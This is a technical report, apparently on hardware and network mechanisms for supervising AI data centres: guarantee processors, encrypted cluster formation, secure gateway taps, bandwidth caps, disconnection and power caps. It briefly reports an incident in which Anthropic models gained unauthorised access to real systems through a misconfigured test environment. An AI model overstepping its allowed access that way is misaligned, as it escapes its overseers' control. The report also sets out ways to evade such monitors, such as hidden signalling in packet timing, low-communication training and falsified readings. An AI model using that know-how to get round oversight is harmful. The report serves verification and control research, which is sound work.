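Cloudflare explains that a typical server's management controller (BMC) is part of the motherboard. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, has a standard called the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) that moves the BMC and other management and security functions to a replaceable card. The group's specification for one such card, *Project Argus* (2023), includes connections for PCIe, hardware debugging and the server's power button, so a supervisor on the card could turn off the whole tray. It would need help from another component to stop one accelerator and leave the other three running.

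Companies already replace the board that carries the management controller. In its version of the GB200 tray, Meta (2025) leaves NVIDIA's management board unused and runs the controller on its own DC-SCM. Suppliers also offer alternatives. Axiado's *AI-Driven Secure Management Card for NVIDIA MGX Platforms* (2024) describes a card that combines the controller with security hardware. The engineering firm Antmicro (2025) has announced a fully open-source module with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. An open design would suit a guarantee processor because outsiders need to be able to inspect the processor.

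Like any device beside the data path, the module is easier to feed false readings than a device in the path. Management controllers have also had serious flaws. NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in controller firmware used in data centres.

A device in a spare PCIe slot could get closer to the model. Petrie and Aarne point out that each tray in a 72-GPU rack has eight slots for drives, some of which may be empty. NVIDIA allows other companies' devices to read accelerator memory directly, so a device in one of these slots could take the snapshots that an auditor needs. However, the data passes through several components, and a sophisticated attacker might make one of them return false contents. The device would also have to rely on another component, such as the management module, to stop a job.

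The network card is more useful because it can both read traffic and block it. *SADRA* (2026), a design for controlling access to resources that machines share, relies on programmable network cards to check every request to another machine in a way that software on the server cannot change or skip. The checks hold even if that software is hostile, but a technician could still install a second card that performs no checks.

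Data can leave a tray by several routes. NVIDIA says its GB200 tray has four network cards for the cluster, two DPUs for storage and management, three slower management ports, and the NVLink connectors at the back. Network-card interlocks would leave the management ports and NVLink open. Closing the management ports is fairly easy, but the 72 GPUs in a rack need NVLink to work together. The rack is therefore the smallest unit that supervisory network cards can sensibly treat as a closed box.

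Much can happen inside that box without the cards detecting it, but frontier training is too large for it. At its full rated speed, a GB200 rack would need

10²⁵ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁷) = 2.8 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 320 days, to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A developer in a hurry has to use many racks, and their traffic passes through the network cards. Running a finished model is different. If the model fits in one rack, the cards may carry little more than prompts and answers.

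Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for a third party to modify. Changing it means working with companies that already have their own systems for configuring and encrypting their clusters, and replacing those systems would probably be possible but expensive. A management module would be easier to introduce because it hardly affects performance, and Petrie and Aarne would fall back on less disruptive parts like this if data-centre companies gave little help.

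### How bandwidth limits the interlock

An interlock could in principle sit on any path into the accelerator. Designers could build it into the accelerator chip, put it on a small chip beside the accelerator, add it to the memory stacks, or use a separate device that relays network traffic. The memory stacks are attractive because they hold the model's parameters, are hard to manufacture, and are needed by every leading accelerator. Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add processors to them. But an interlock there would have to handle far more data than one on the network, and any extra distance between chip and memory slows the accelerator.

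The earlier estimate of 75 operations per byte is for AES-256, a standard cipher that puts each byte through 14 rounds of about four operations each. Petrie and Aarne round this to 50 operations, then add 25 for the calculation that lets a receiver detect altered data. For the path to the server and the wider network, the paper's printed formula repeats the memory bandwidth by mistake. The correct calculation, 128 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵), gives the paper's stated result of 0.5%.

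The table applies the same calculation to Rubin. The last column gives the load as a share of one H100's computing power, so that the two generations can be compared. Rubin is much faster than the H100, so the load would be a smaller share of its own computing power.

| Data path | H100, GB a second | Share of an H100 to encrypt it | Rubin, GB a second | Share of an H100 to encrypt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
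| Accelerator to memory | 3,000 | 11% | 22,000 | 83% |
| Accelerator to accelerator (NVLink) | 900 | 3% | 3,600 | 14% |
| To the server and wider network | 128 | 0.5% | 225 | 0.9% |

The last Rubin figure is the network bandwidth of a whole tray divided by its number of GPUs. NVIDIA gives 7.2 terabits a second for all the tray's network connections, and the technology integrator WWT lists four GPUs per tray, which makes 225 gigabytes a second for each GPU. The H100's figure of 128 is the capacity of its PCIe link, and a network card usually carries less than that.

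Network bandwidth is also growing fast. AWS's GB200 racks have 28.8 terabits a second of it between 72 GPUs, or 50 gigabytes a second each. The GB300 has about 100, and Rubin's cluster cards have 200. Petrie and Aarne wanted the guarantee processor's encryption to handle 100 or 200 gigabytes a second, so current hardware has already reached the top of their range. An interlock designed for one generation may be too slow for the next, a problem that a device measuring only power does not have.

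Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that data-centre companies might accept a cost increase of 1 to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require the system, and 20% if it has high-level support. The cost of encrypting the wider network falls within the lowest range. Encrypting NVLink, at 3%, would be acceptable only if regulations required it, and encrypting memory, at 11%, only with high-level support. The real costs could be higher. Asad and Grunseid measured a training slowdown of 10 to 13% on Blackwell GPUs, which would exceed the 5% tolerance.

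Dedicated circuits, which modern network cards have, can reduce the delay. AES-GCM, the usual way of applying AES, lets the hardware prepare most of the cipher before the data arrives and then combine the two in one quick step. Each message needs a number that the device has never used with the same key. Even one repetition could let an attacker work out secret information, so the device must keep track of the numbers it has used. A simpler interlock could leave encryption to existing hardware and only read data from a buffer as it passes.

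If full encryption is too expensive, the devices could authenticate a random sample of the traffic. Every block carries what looks like a signature, but only some signatures are real, and a secret shared by the sender and receiver determines which. The receiver checks a random selection of the real ones. If it checks one block in 1,000, an attacker who alters 1,000 blocks has about a 37% chance of escaping detection (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). For 5,000 blocks, the chance is below 1%. This method works against large-scale falsification but may miss a few altered blocks, and it does not keep the data secret. The devices could authenticate all of the most important messages, such as the logs of operations.

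### Keys that decide which machines may communicate

Encryption also lets guarantee processors control the size and layout of a cluster. A machine without the right key cannot read another machine's data, so whoever controls the keys can decide which machines may work together. Petrie and Aarne call this encrypted cluster formation.

The process starts with a declared map of the cluster, which lists every device and the devices to which it will send data. Each guarantee processor finds its recipients on the map and obtains their public keys. It can get the keys from an outside authority, which first approves the connections and may limit their bandwidth or duration. Or it can look them up in a local table, usually from the accelerator's manufacturer, in which case nobody has to approve the cluster.

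Each processor then creates a random session key for the data it will send. It encrypts a copy of this key with each approved recipient's public key and sends out the encrypted copies. The recipients decrypt the session key, check the approval if the rules require one, and load the key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data. The accelerators can now exchange data at full speed, because the slow public-key calculations happen only at the start.

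With one session key per sender, the reference cluster would need 72,000 keys. With a separate key for each pair of sender and recipient, it could need more than 5 billion if every accelerator communicated with every other. Sharing one key among all of a sender's recipients suits AI training, in which one machine often sends the same data to many others. But an attacker who breaks into one device can use its keys to read data from every machine that sends to it, and can send other recipients false data in those machines' names. Each sender could make forgery harder by occasionally using its private key to sign a fingerprint of what it has sent.

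Some network switches also do calculations on the data they carry, such as adding up results from many accelerators. These switches would need their own guarantee processors and keys, because they must decrypt the numbers to add them.

An outside authority could use this procedure to prevent a large cluster from forming, or to end its permission after a set time, but it would have to respond quickly. At Meta's failure rate for Llama 3, one job across the reference cluster would stop about 39 times a day, and technicians may have to replace a machine before the job restarts. Each replacement changes the map and could require a new approval. If approval took an hour, the cluster would spend most of its time waiting. The authority could avoid this by approving spare machines in advance.

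### Amazon's Nitro

Nitro is the closest thing to a supervisory layer in large-scale use. According to AWS (2024), it underlies all rented machines launched since the beginning of 2018 on EC2, the company's main computing service. AWS also uses it with racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs, which shows that a company can already put its own network security hardware into an NVIDIA system.

AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes one or more cards that are physically separate from the main board that runs customers' software. These cards handle all the server's network and storage connections. The main card, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and the systems that manage EC2. A security chip on the main board controls the physical reset pins of the processors and the management controller. At start-up, the chip holds them in reset until the Nitro Controller has checked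 their firmware. If the Nitro Controller detects changes to its own firmware, the server goes out of service.

The Controller can also start, stop or reset a server, even when the customer has the whole machine and no AWS software runs on the main processors. It does this through a private connection to the management controller and through the security chip. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the Controller waits for authenticated commands and never opens a connection to the management network itself. Any attempt to do so would be a clear sign of a fault or a break-in. AWS's management systems fetch measurements from the Controller at intervals, and a supervisory layer could collect its measurements the same way.

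Nitro protects AWS and its customers from other customers, and protects customers from AWS's own staff. The cards encrypt traffic between compatible servers with keys that neither staff nor customers can read, and AWS reports no effect on performance. AWS states that its operators have no way to access customers' machines. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design at AWS's request (Redford, 2023, *AWS Nitro System API & Security Claims*). According to AWS (2026), the review affirmed all of the company's security claims.

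None of this restrains AWS itself, which designs the cards, signs their firmware, can update them while they run, and operates the systems that send them commands. For Nitro to supervise AWS, an outsider would need control over firmware updates and some way to inspect the hardware. Nitro is good evidence that a separate card can control servers on a large scale without slowing them much, but it is little evidence of how well such a card would resist its owner's attempts to subvert it.

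### NVIDIA's BlueField

NVIDIA sells a similar arrangement to other cloud companies. Its BlueField DPUs have managed north-south traffic for some time, but software on the server configured the separate cards for east-west traffic. NVIDIA's Astra design, introduced for the Rubin generation, connects the new BlueField-4 DPU directly to those cards and lets it control their settings. The cloud company sends its rules to the DPU over a separate management connection, and the tenant's software cannot change them. NVIDIA says this is the first time the DPU has controlled all network traffic to and from the tray. The company offers Astra on select Rubin systems.

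Supervision would need fewer points of control if DPUs set the rules for the network cards. A cluster of 1,000 Rubin racks has 18,000 DPUs and 72,000 network cards. The BlueField-4 DPU also starts the servers and loads their operating systems over the network, so it can apply rules before a tenant's software runs.

However, east-west traffic does not pass through the DPU. NVIDIA says that the DPU's connection carries 800 gigabits a second, compared with 6,400 for the tray's four other cards, and that those cards enforce the rules themselves. A guarantee processor on the DPU could therefore block connections and collect measurements, but it could not read everything the accelerators send to other racks. The cards themselves would need guarantee processors to do that.

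BlueField protects a cloud company from its tenants. NVIDIA states that tenant software cannot disable or bypass the controls, but the cloud company sets the rules and can change them. A developer that owns its cluster would therefore control the hardware that supervises it.

### Open designs that outsiders can inspect

Nitro and BlueField are proprietary, and rival companies or governments may not trust them. Petrie and colleagues suggest starting from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for a root of trust. A root of trust is the part of a device that holds its keys and checks its firmware at start-up. OpenTitan is a general design for security chips, and Caliptra is meant for larger data-centre chips. Both protect a device's users from altered firmware, but neither monitors AI workloads, so engineers would have to add the guarantee processor's other functions. They would also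 have to prevent the machine's owner from changing the rules unilaterally.

An open design does not prove that a factory built the chip correctly. Petrie and Aarne propose scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing them with the published design. Using an FPGA might help, because its regular structure makes hidden changes easier to find. A system could also use three processors from different manufacturers and act only when two agree. But using more suppliers creates more chances for someone to plant a component that sabotages the accelerator.

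They estimate that assessing existing network cards would take 2 to 4 person-years, and designing an open guarantee processor another 10 to 40. A compute-graph language and its tools would add about 24. They put the budget for the whole effort, including a tamper-evident enclosure, at $10 million to $100 million. If the parts fit existing machines easily, deployment could follow in 2 to 4 years. Otherwise, the system will have to wait for accelerator designers to build it into a new generation. They wrote this in April 2025 and wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, which their estimate allowed only if work started almost at once and integration proved easy.

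## In the data-centre network

Covering every server tray takes thousands of supervisory devices. Further from the accelerators, traffic converges on fewer cables, so one device can cover many machines, whatever make of accelerator they contain. But machines can do a great deal of work without sending anything that far.

Most proposals for this part of the cluster use network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable. Stock exchanges already use fast taps to keep records of trading. The designs for AI supervision are still proposals, and the most detailed one has been tried only in a small simulation. By contrast, one leading AI developer already limits outgoing bandwidth.

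### Three positions compared

| Position | What a supervisor can see | What it can cut | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet gateway | Prompts, answers, remote logins and all other traffic in or out | Contact with customers, remote staff and outside storage | Work that stays inside the site |
| Links between machines | Data that accelerators exchange, and the files and models they load | Cooperation between racks, and access to storage | Traffic within a rack |
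| Management network | Commands, firmware updates, power and temperature readings | Remote administration and, through the management controllers, power to whole servers | The content of the computation |

The gateway carries very little traffic. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note (Cankaya, 2026), estimates that a unit of 256 Hopper GPUs serving a language model sends customers about 0.77 gigabits a second, most of it packaging around the text. The links that join the unit to others can carry about 205,000 gigabits a second. At the same rate per GPU, the whole reference cluster would send about 220 gigabits a second outside, which three ordinary 100-gigabit links could carry. Newer GPUs produce text faster, but the gap would still be very large.

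The management network is a better place to act than to observe. A supervisor there could record who restarted a server or changed its firmware, and could order the management controllers to turn servers off, but it would learn little about what the accelerators compute. This network also has its own wiring, so traffic could use it to bypass a supervisory device at the gateway. A complete design would have to route the network's outside connection through the same device or remove that connection. Cankaya's comparison does not cover the management network.

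### A packet's path through the Secure Gateway Device

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design for the gateway. Its Secure Gateway Device is for two parties that distrust each other. The company that runs the cluster wants to keep its models and customers' data secret, and an outside auditor wants evidence that the company has declared all its work. The device is an interlock on everything that enters or leaves the cluster. It is meant to stop the company from getting the results of hidden work out unnoticed, but it does not stop that work from running.

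A customer's request reaches the site encrypted, and a gateway computer at the edge decrypts it. The readable packet then enters the device before reaching the internal network. Some companies also encrypt traffic inside the site. In that case the device records the encrypted version, and the company keeps the keys so that a secure facility can decrypt the record later.

The device first cleans the packet's header, which holds addresses and connection details. Senders can choose some header values freely and could hide a message in them, so the device replaces those values with random ones. Neither party may control the random numbers, because it could use them to send its own messages. The two parties therefore use a coin-flip protocol. Each party's equipment commits to a number before both are revealed, which prevents either party from changing its number after seeing the other's. The device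 then combines the two numbers. It prepares the random values in bulk so that packets do not have to wait, and keeps a table of the original values so that replies reach the right connection.

The device then re-times the packets, holding them briefly and releasing them on a fixed schedule so that the gaps between them carry no information. A delay of 10 to 100 milliseconds is tolerable because a language model typically takes about that long to produce each token.

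The device also computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the contents of each group of packets. It sends only the hashes to the auditor, over a separate fibre, while the packets continue to the server that will answer them. The answer goes through the same steps on its way out.

Meanwhile, the company stores the full contents. The auditor can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it. The company delivers the data to a secure verification facility, which checks it against the hash and reruns the prompt on the declared model. If the answer is the same, the record is genuine. The auditor never sees the data. This works only if the facility can reproduce an answer almost exactly, which is difficult because small rounding differences between runs can change a model's output. Cankaya and colleagues point to recent software that gives identical results when the hardware, the programs and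 the number of requests processed together are the same.

Hashing packets in larger groups would take less storage, but the facility would have to rerun more work to check each hash. One hash per month would force it to rerun a month of work. Very small groups, though, would expose customers' data. If a hash covered a single token, the auditor could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and look up the match. Hashing 100 packets together would prevent this.

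### Checking the device without a jointly trusted processor

Two rival governments would struggle to agree on a chip they both trust. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of chip manufacturing that concluded no single checking technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Their design avoids the problem by letting each party watch the other's equipment.

Passive optical splitters can copy the network's traffic. A splitter is a piece of glass that diverts a fixed share of the light in a fibre into a second fibre. It has no processor and no firmware that anyone could alter. An optical isolator next to the splitter lets light through in one direction only, so the party that receives the copy cannot send anything back.

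The auditor supplies the processor that computes the hashes. A splitter on its output gives the company a copy of everything the auditor receives. The company recomputes the hashes from its own data to confirm that nothing else is leaving. Before reaching the auditor, the hashes pass through a re-timing stage that the company controls, in case the auditor's processor is sending messages through their timing. A second splitter after that stage lets the auditor confirm that the company has not altered the hashes. Both parties also receive copies of the cleaned packets and can check that the device used the agreed random numbers.

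Each party therefore needs to trust only its own processors and the physics of light in glass. People still have to inspect the site to check that the splitters are where the plans show and that no cable bypasses them.

### How many records to check

The auditor does not need to check everything. Suppose a share p of the records is false and the auditor checks k of them at random. The chance that every checked record is genuine is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

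1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 0.1% of the records are false and the auditor makes 3,200 checks, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96%. This chance does not depend on the total number of records, so a site ten times larger needs no more checks. In the reference cluster, 0.1% of the accelerators is 72, or one rack. If only 0.01% of the records were false, the same 3,200 checks would have a 27% chance of finding one, and the auditor would need about 32,000 checks to reach 96%.

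Random checks are good at exposing a violation that continues for months, but they would probably miss a single large export. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a site with 100,000 GPUs that sends out 40 gigabytes a second. At that rate, exporting a one-terabyte model would take 25 seconds. That is less than a millionth of a year's records, so 3,200 random checks over the year would have about a 0.25% chance of including any of it. The auditor would also have to look for unusual transfers, or the site would need a limit on outgoing bandwidth.

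Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives needed to store a year of records would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. At 40 gigabytes a second, the records would total 1,260 petabytes a year and fill 45,000 drives of 28 terabytes each. They regard the estimate as a generous upper limit, because it assumes that the company wraps every token separately in about 200 bytes of packaging and compresses nothing.

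### How close the device is to working

Nobody has yet shown the complete device working at full speed. A Python simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,600 times as much. They call the proposal conceptual and acknowledge it still needs testing.

The case that this hardware can run at full network speed rests on components that others have built for different purposes. Researchers have cleaned packet headers at 100 gigabits a second with programmable network switches. The German stock exchange uses dozens of taps built on FPGAs (reconfigurable chips), and commercial FPGA taps run at 10 to 400 gigabits a second. Hashing 410 gigabits a second would use about 13% of an FPGA that costs around $4,000. This is good evidence that each step can be fast enough, but combining the steps in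 equipment that two hostile parties can both check is a separate engineering problem.

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Cankaya estimates that materials for a site with 200,000 GPUs would cost $885,000, even with 100 times the expected traffic. That is about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's first Colossus data centre. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Even a finished device would leave some capacity for hidden signalling, which they consider the main unsolved technical problem.

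The scheme also assumes that the site has no other exit for data. Inspectors would have to rule out extra cables, radio links and hidden storage devices, which the design does not cover. Simple mistakes can make such assumptions false. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after reaching the internet through a misconfigured test environment run by another company. The people responsible for that environment were wrong about its exits, although it was not a physically monitored data centre.

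### Taps on the links between machines

Taps inside the site could detect hidden work directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines how an auditor might use them. The taps record a random sample of the data that accelerators send and receive, including the small programs, called kernels, that they execute. The auditor reruns some of the kernels on separate chips that both parties have secured, to confirm that the kernels do what their instructions indicate. The auditor then checks whether the recorded traffic fits the work the company declared, and only that work.

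Baker and colleagues call this last step an unsolved problem. An auditor could work out what traffic the declared code should produce, or try to reconstruct the code from the traffic. Taps that can also send data might allow a simpler test. They would fill most of the cluster's memory with random numbers and then retrieve them, which would show that the memory had no room for a large hidden model at that moment.

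The network carries too much data to record everything. A tap on a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, and the reference cluster has 72,000 network cards of about that speed. Cankaya suggests putting splitters on every link between large groups of accelerators and using an optical switch to connect the recording equipment to one randomly chosen link at a time. Recording 0.01% of the traffic between one group and the rest would produce about 20 gigabits a second, which a single FPGA could probably handle. The equipment for a group worth $12 million would cost about $25,000, or 0.2% of the group's value.

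Such a small sample can still be useful because the blocks of numbers that accelerators exchange during training are so large and specific that each one effectively identifies the computation that produced it. The company would label every block with its job, layer and training step, and the auditor would rerun that step to see whether it produces the same numbers. Since the company cannot predict which link the switch will select, it would have to label every block accurately.

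Links to storage carry less traffic on average, so taps there could hash all of it. They would show which datasets a job reads and when it loads or saves a model. Cankaya estimates their cost at 0.3 to 0.5% of the data centre's and ranks them second in priority, after the gateway.

The splitters may make the cluster less reliable. They take 5 or 10% of the light from a working link, and modern links have little to spare. Cankaya infers from Meta's published measurements that a 10% split would noticeably raise the failure rate across a large site, and a brief fault on one link can interrupt an entire training job.

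Copper cables are a bigger obstacle because a passive device cannot split an electrical signal. The NVLink connections inside a 72-GPU rack are copper. To tap them, NVIDIA would have to modify its switch chips, or another manufacturer would have to build a suitable signal repeater into the cable. Cankaya expects either change to take at least a year before production could start. Some groups of accelerators are also far larger than a rack. Google's TPU pods can contain more than 9,000, so a company could complete a frontier training run inside one pod without sending any data past a tap at its edge.

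Baker and colleagues note that taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the auditor's equipment can obtain the key. Confidential computing withholds the keys even from the company that runs the cluster, so it would prevent the taps from reading the traffic.

Ordinary network equipment already provides a rougher picture. *An End-to-End Assurance Framework for AI/ML Workloads in Datacenters* (2025) describes a monitoring service that can trace which machines and links each job uses. It combines sampled packets and counters from switches and network cards with logs from the software that accelerators use to communicate. A cloud company could supervise its tenants this way, but an outside auditor would have to trust logs that the cloud company controls.

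Neither kind of tap has had a full-scale trial. In April 2026 Cankaya was still calling for a first pilot, on a small cluster that only runs trained models.

### Caps on outgoing bandwidth

A bandwidth cap on outgoing traffic limits how much data can leave in a given time. It is meant to prevent the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The weights of a frontier model are very large, so a low cap makes copying them slow. At 10 megabytes a second, one terabyte takes about 28 hours to leave, and at 1 megabyte a second it takes almost 12 days. This delay gives security staff time to notice and block the transfer.

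Anthropic uses such caps. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes preliminary limits on data leaving the environments that hold its weights, and calls them more experimental than the company's other new controls. Anthropic hoped to lower the limits over time until a thief would have great difficulty stealing the weights before being detected, even after breaking into much of the system. Setting the limits up had also forced the company to find out what data was leaving and why. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists the caps among its current controls. Neither document gives the permitted rate.

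A cap has to leave room for legitimate traffic, so it is much weaker around a cluster that serves customers. At the reference cluster's 220 gigabits a second, or about 27 gigabytes a second, a one-terabyte model could be copied out in 37 seconds. If the company sent only the text, at about 4 bytes a token instead of 250, it could lower the cap enough that copying the model out would take 38 minutes. A thief who used the full capacity would leave none for customers, which staff would notice quickly. Caps work best for training clusters and weight storage, because little data needs to leave them.

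OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes a different control, a policy of blocking outgoing connections from research systems unless staff have approved the route. This restricts where data can go but not how much can leave. In August 2026, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI was also tightening the isolation of workloads that run code written by its models.

These measures restrain thieves, and perhaps the models themselves, but not Anthropic or OpenAI, which set the limits and can lift them.

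### Caps between groups of accelerators

A bandwidth cap inside the cluster would let each group of accelerators run trained models while preventing many groups from combining to train a large one. It resembles encrypted cluster formation but is cruder, because it restricts how fast machines can communicate rather than which ones may do so.

In ordinary large-scale training, each group works on different data. After each step, the groups combine their results, which are about as large as the model. Suppose the model is one terabyte and a step takes 10 seconds of computing. A GB300 rack can send about 7,200 gigabytes a second to other racks, so the exchange takes a fraction of a second. A cap of 10 gigabytes a second per rack would lengthen the exchange to 100 seconds and make the training run take about 11 times as long. The cap would hardly affect serving customers, because a rack sends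 them only about 0.03 gigabytes a second.

Low-communication training undermines the cap. Each group trains separately for many steps before the groups merge their results. If they merge every 500 steps, they compute for 5,000 seconds and then exchange data for 100, so the same cap slows the run by only 2%. To halve the run's speed, the supervisor would have to lower the cap to 0.2 gigabytes a second. Customers' answers would still fit within that limit, but loading a new one-terabyte model onto a rack would take 83 minutes. Compressing the exchanged data would weaken the cap further.

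The size of the groups matters as much as the cap. A limit between TPU pods does not restrict training inside a pod of 9,000 accelerators. Other ways of identifying training by its traffic look no stronger. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), doubt that bandwidth within a server distinguishes training from use, since both benefit from spreading work over several chips. They also consider a rule that lets data flow from one group of chips to another but not back. This would suit a finished model, which passes data through its layers in one direction, but not training, which also has to send corrections backwards. The rule would probably require custom network equipment, and it is unclear how easily a company could evade it.

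### Disconnecting the cables

The simplest network control is to disconnect a link physically. Software can turn off a port on a switch, but anyone who controls the switch can turn it on again. Pulling a cable, or opening a relay that only the supervisor can close, cannot be reversed through the switch. Inspectors can also see that the link is disconnected, although they still have to search for other routes. Guillotine, the paper design for containing a dangerous model, includes disconnection as one of several graded levels of isolation.

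The effects depend on which link the supervisor cuts. The gateway is the easiest place to cut because only a few fibres leave the building. Disconnecting them stops a model from sending anything out and prevents a remote attacker from controlling the model, but it also cuts off every customer at once. Cankaya estimates that a 256-GPU unit earns about $100,000 a day from selling tokens, so the reference cluster could lose around $28 million a day. A training run that keeps its data on site, however, could continue as before.

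Cutting the links between racks stops any job that needs them, usually within seconds. Each rack can still run a model that fits inside it, so the supervisor would also have to cut the gateway to stop such a model from communicating with the outside.

If the supervisor cuts only the storage links, a job may continue until it needs more data or a machine fails. At the rate of unexpected failures in Meta's Llama 3 run, a single job running across the reference cluster would stop about every 42 minutes. Without storage, it could not save its progress or reload the last saved version, so the company would lose all work since the last save. To pause a job without destroying work, the supervisor should let it save first, unless the saved copy is itself the danger.

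The most awkward side effect is the loss of remote repair. Technicians often diagnose and restart servers from elsewhere over the management network. If the supervisor disconnects that network too, they have to go to the machines in person, and the supervisor can no longer receive readings or turn servers off. A separate emergency line would solve this, but it would also be another network connection out of the site, so it would need its own supervisory device, preferably one that passes only a short list of permitted commands and readings.

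## In the power and cooling systems

Cutting the electricity stops all the accelerators, whatever their make or software, whereas cutting the network leaves them running. Every data centre already has switches and meters for its power supply, but data centres also have a lot of equipment to keep computers running when the electricity fails.

A supervisor can use the power supply to slow or stop the chips in three ways. A power cap lowers the amount of power the chips may draw, which slows them. An orderly shutdown gives jobs time to save their progress before the machines switch off. Opening a breaker cuts the electricity at once and does not depend on the software. Data-centre companies already use all three methods for their own purposes, but outsiders can require them to do so only in narrow circumstances, such as emergencies on the Texas grid.

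### From the substation to the chip

Power arrives at the site's substation and then passes through a backup supply, usually an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). A UPS is a bank of batteries with electronics that take over as soon as the grid's voltage drops. The batteries last long enough to cover a brief disturbance or to give a diesel generator time to start. Distribution units then divide the power into circuits for rows and racks, and these circuits feed the power shelves.

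A central UPS typically supplies 2 to 5 megawatts, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. At 130 kilowatts per rack, one UPS can power 15 to 38 racks of the reference cluster.

| Point in the chain | What it can meter | What a supervisor can do there | Accelerators affected |
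|---|---|---|---|
| Substation | The site's draw from the grid | Disconnect the site from the grid | 72,000 |
| Central UPS | A block of racks | Disconnect the block, including from its batteries | About 1,100 to 2,700 |
| Distribution unit | Each circuit | Disconnect a rack or a row | 72 or more |
| Rack power shelves | The rack | Disconnect the rack | 72 |
| Management controller | The tray | Cap the tray or turn it off | 4 |
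| Accelerator firmware | The chip | Cap the chip | 1 |

Opening the breaker at the substation is the simplest of these actions, but it may not affect the computation. The accelerators keep working if the batteries and generators can carry the full load, but stop if the site has followed AMD's advice and left them without battery backup. To be sure of stopping them, a supervisor has to cut the power between the backup supply and the racks, or control the generators as well.

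Many sites also duplicate their supply. Automation World's *Why AI Factories Need A New Industrial Automation Architecture*, by Aaron Crews of the automation company Emerson, mentions "2N" designs, in which two complete UPS systems can each carry the whole load. A supervisor would have to open the breakers on both to cut the power. Within a rack, all eight power shelves feed the same metal bar, so switching off one normally moves its load to the others.

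The switches are fast. In the disturbance NERC reviewed, automatic protection detected each short circuit on a high-voltage line and isolated it within 42 to 66 milliseconds. Commands to a management controller or power shelf travel over a network and usually take seconds. Deciding to give the order and proving it is genuine will take much longer than either.

### Capping power

A GPU's firmware enforces a power limit that an administrator can set. When the chip reaches the limit, the firmware lowers its clock speed and voltage. Management software can divide a power budget for a rack or a whole hall among the chips by setting their limits.

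NVIDIA sells a product of this kind called Mission Control. According to NVIDIA's *Accelerate Token Production in AI Factories Using Unified Services and Real-Time AI*, earlier versions assigned jobs to machines first and applied power limits afterwards. Version 3.0 adds a "domain power service" that factors power into where each job runs. It works with the common job schedulers Slurm and Kubernetes, and exchanges information with the building's management system to account for the site's limits. Administrators can choose a profile that favours either performance or efficiency.

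In NVIDIA's one published example, a data centre with the efficiency profile ran at 85% power and lost 7% of its throughput. The reference cluster would save 19.5 megawatts at that setting, and its output per unit of energy would rise by about 9% (0.93 ÷ 0.85 = 1.09). NVIDIA does not name the workload and has a product to sell, but basic physics makes the figure plausible. The power that a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to

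V² × f,

where V is the voltage and f the clock speed. If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock speed, power grows with the cube of f. Cutting power to 85% then lowers the clock speed to 0.85^(1/3), or about 95%, which is a 5% slowdown.

A mild cap therefore slows the owner's work only slightly, which makes it a weak restraint. By the same formula, halving a chip's speed would mean cutting its power to an eighth, but the formula stops being accurate well before that, because the voltage cannot fall below a minimum and memory and network cards draw power even when the chip is slow. A supervisor would have to measure how a deep cap affects each kind of work. Token generation would probably slow less than prompt processing, because its speed is limited mostly by memory.

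A cap on the whole site also lets the owner decide what to slow. The owner could give one model full power and switch off everything else, so the cap limits the site's total computation but not any particular model's share of it.

The company that runs the cluster controls the power limits in Mission Control, whose services run as ordinary software on virtual machines. Anyone who takes over that software can lift the limits. A supervisor could set a more independent limit by making each rack's breaker trip above a permitted level. The owner would then have to keep the chips below that level or lose power to the rack. The breaker would need a generous margin, because Crews notes that training jobs synchronise thousands of accelerators, which makes a site's demand jump by megawatts within seconds.

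### What a power meter reveals

The utility's meter is the one device in the chain that an outsider usually controls already. It shows only a total, but this limits how much computation could have taken place. Even at full speed, a GB200 rack would need about 320 days, or 7,700 hours, to reach the EU AI Act's threshold. At 120 kilowatts, it would use

120 × 7,700 = 924,000 kilowatt-hours, or about 0.9 gigawatt-hours.

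A site that has used less than this cannot have trained a model past the threshold on such racks, at least in 8-bit arithmetic. Using more does not prove that a site has trained one, because the reference cluster uses that much energy in about seven hours and the meter cannot show what the energy was for. The limit also falls as chips become more efficient, and the utility's meter does not measure power that the site generates itself.

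Faster power readings from individual racks reveal more and can help distinguish training from serving customers. During training, accelerators calculate at the same time and then wait for one another's data, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, whereas power use for serving customers follows demand. Petrie and Aarne consider power readings hard to falsify without physically altering the equipment. They suggest using them to cross-check other evidence, for example by testing whether a declared number of operations fits the energy consumed. The prototype of their guarantee processor takes such readings at high resolution.

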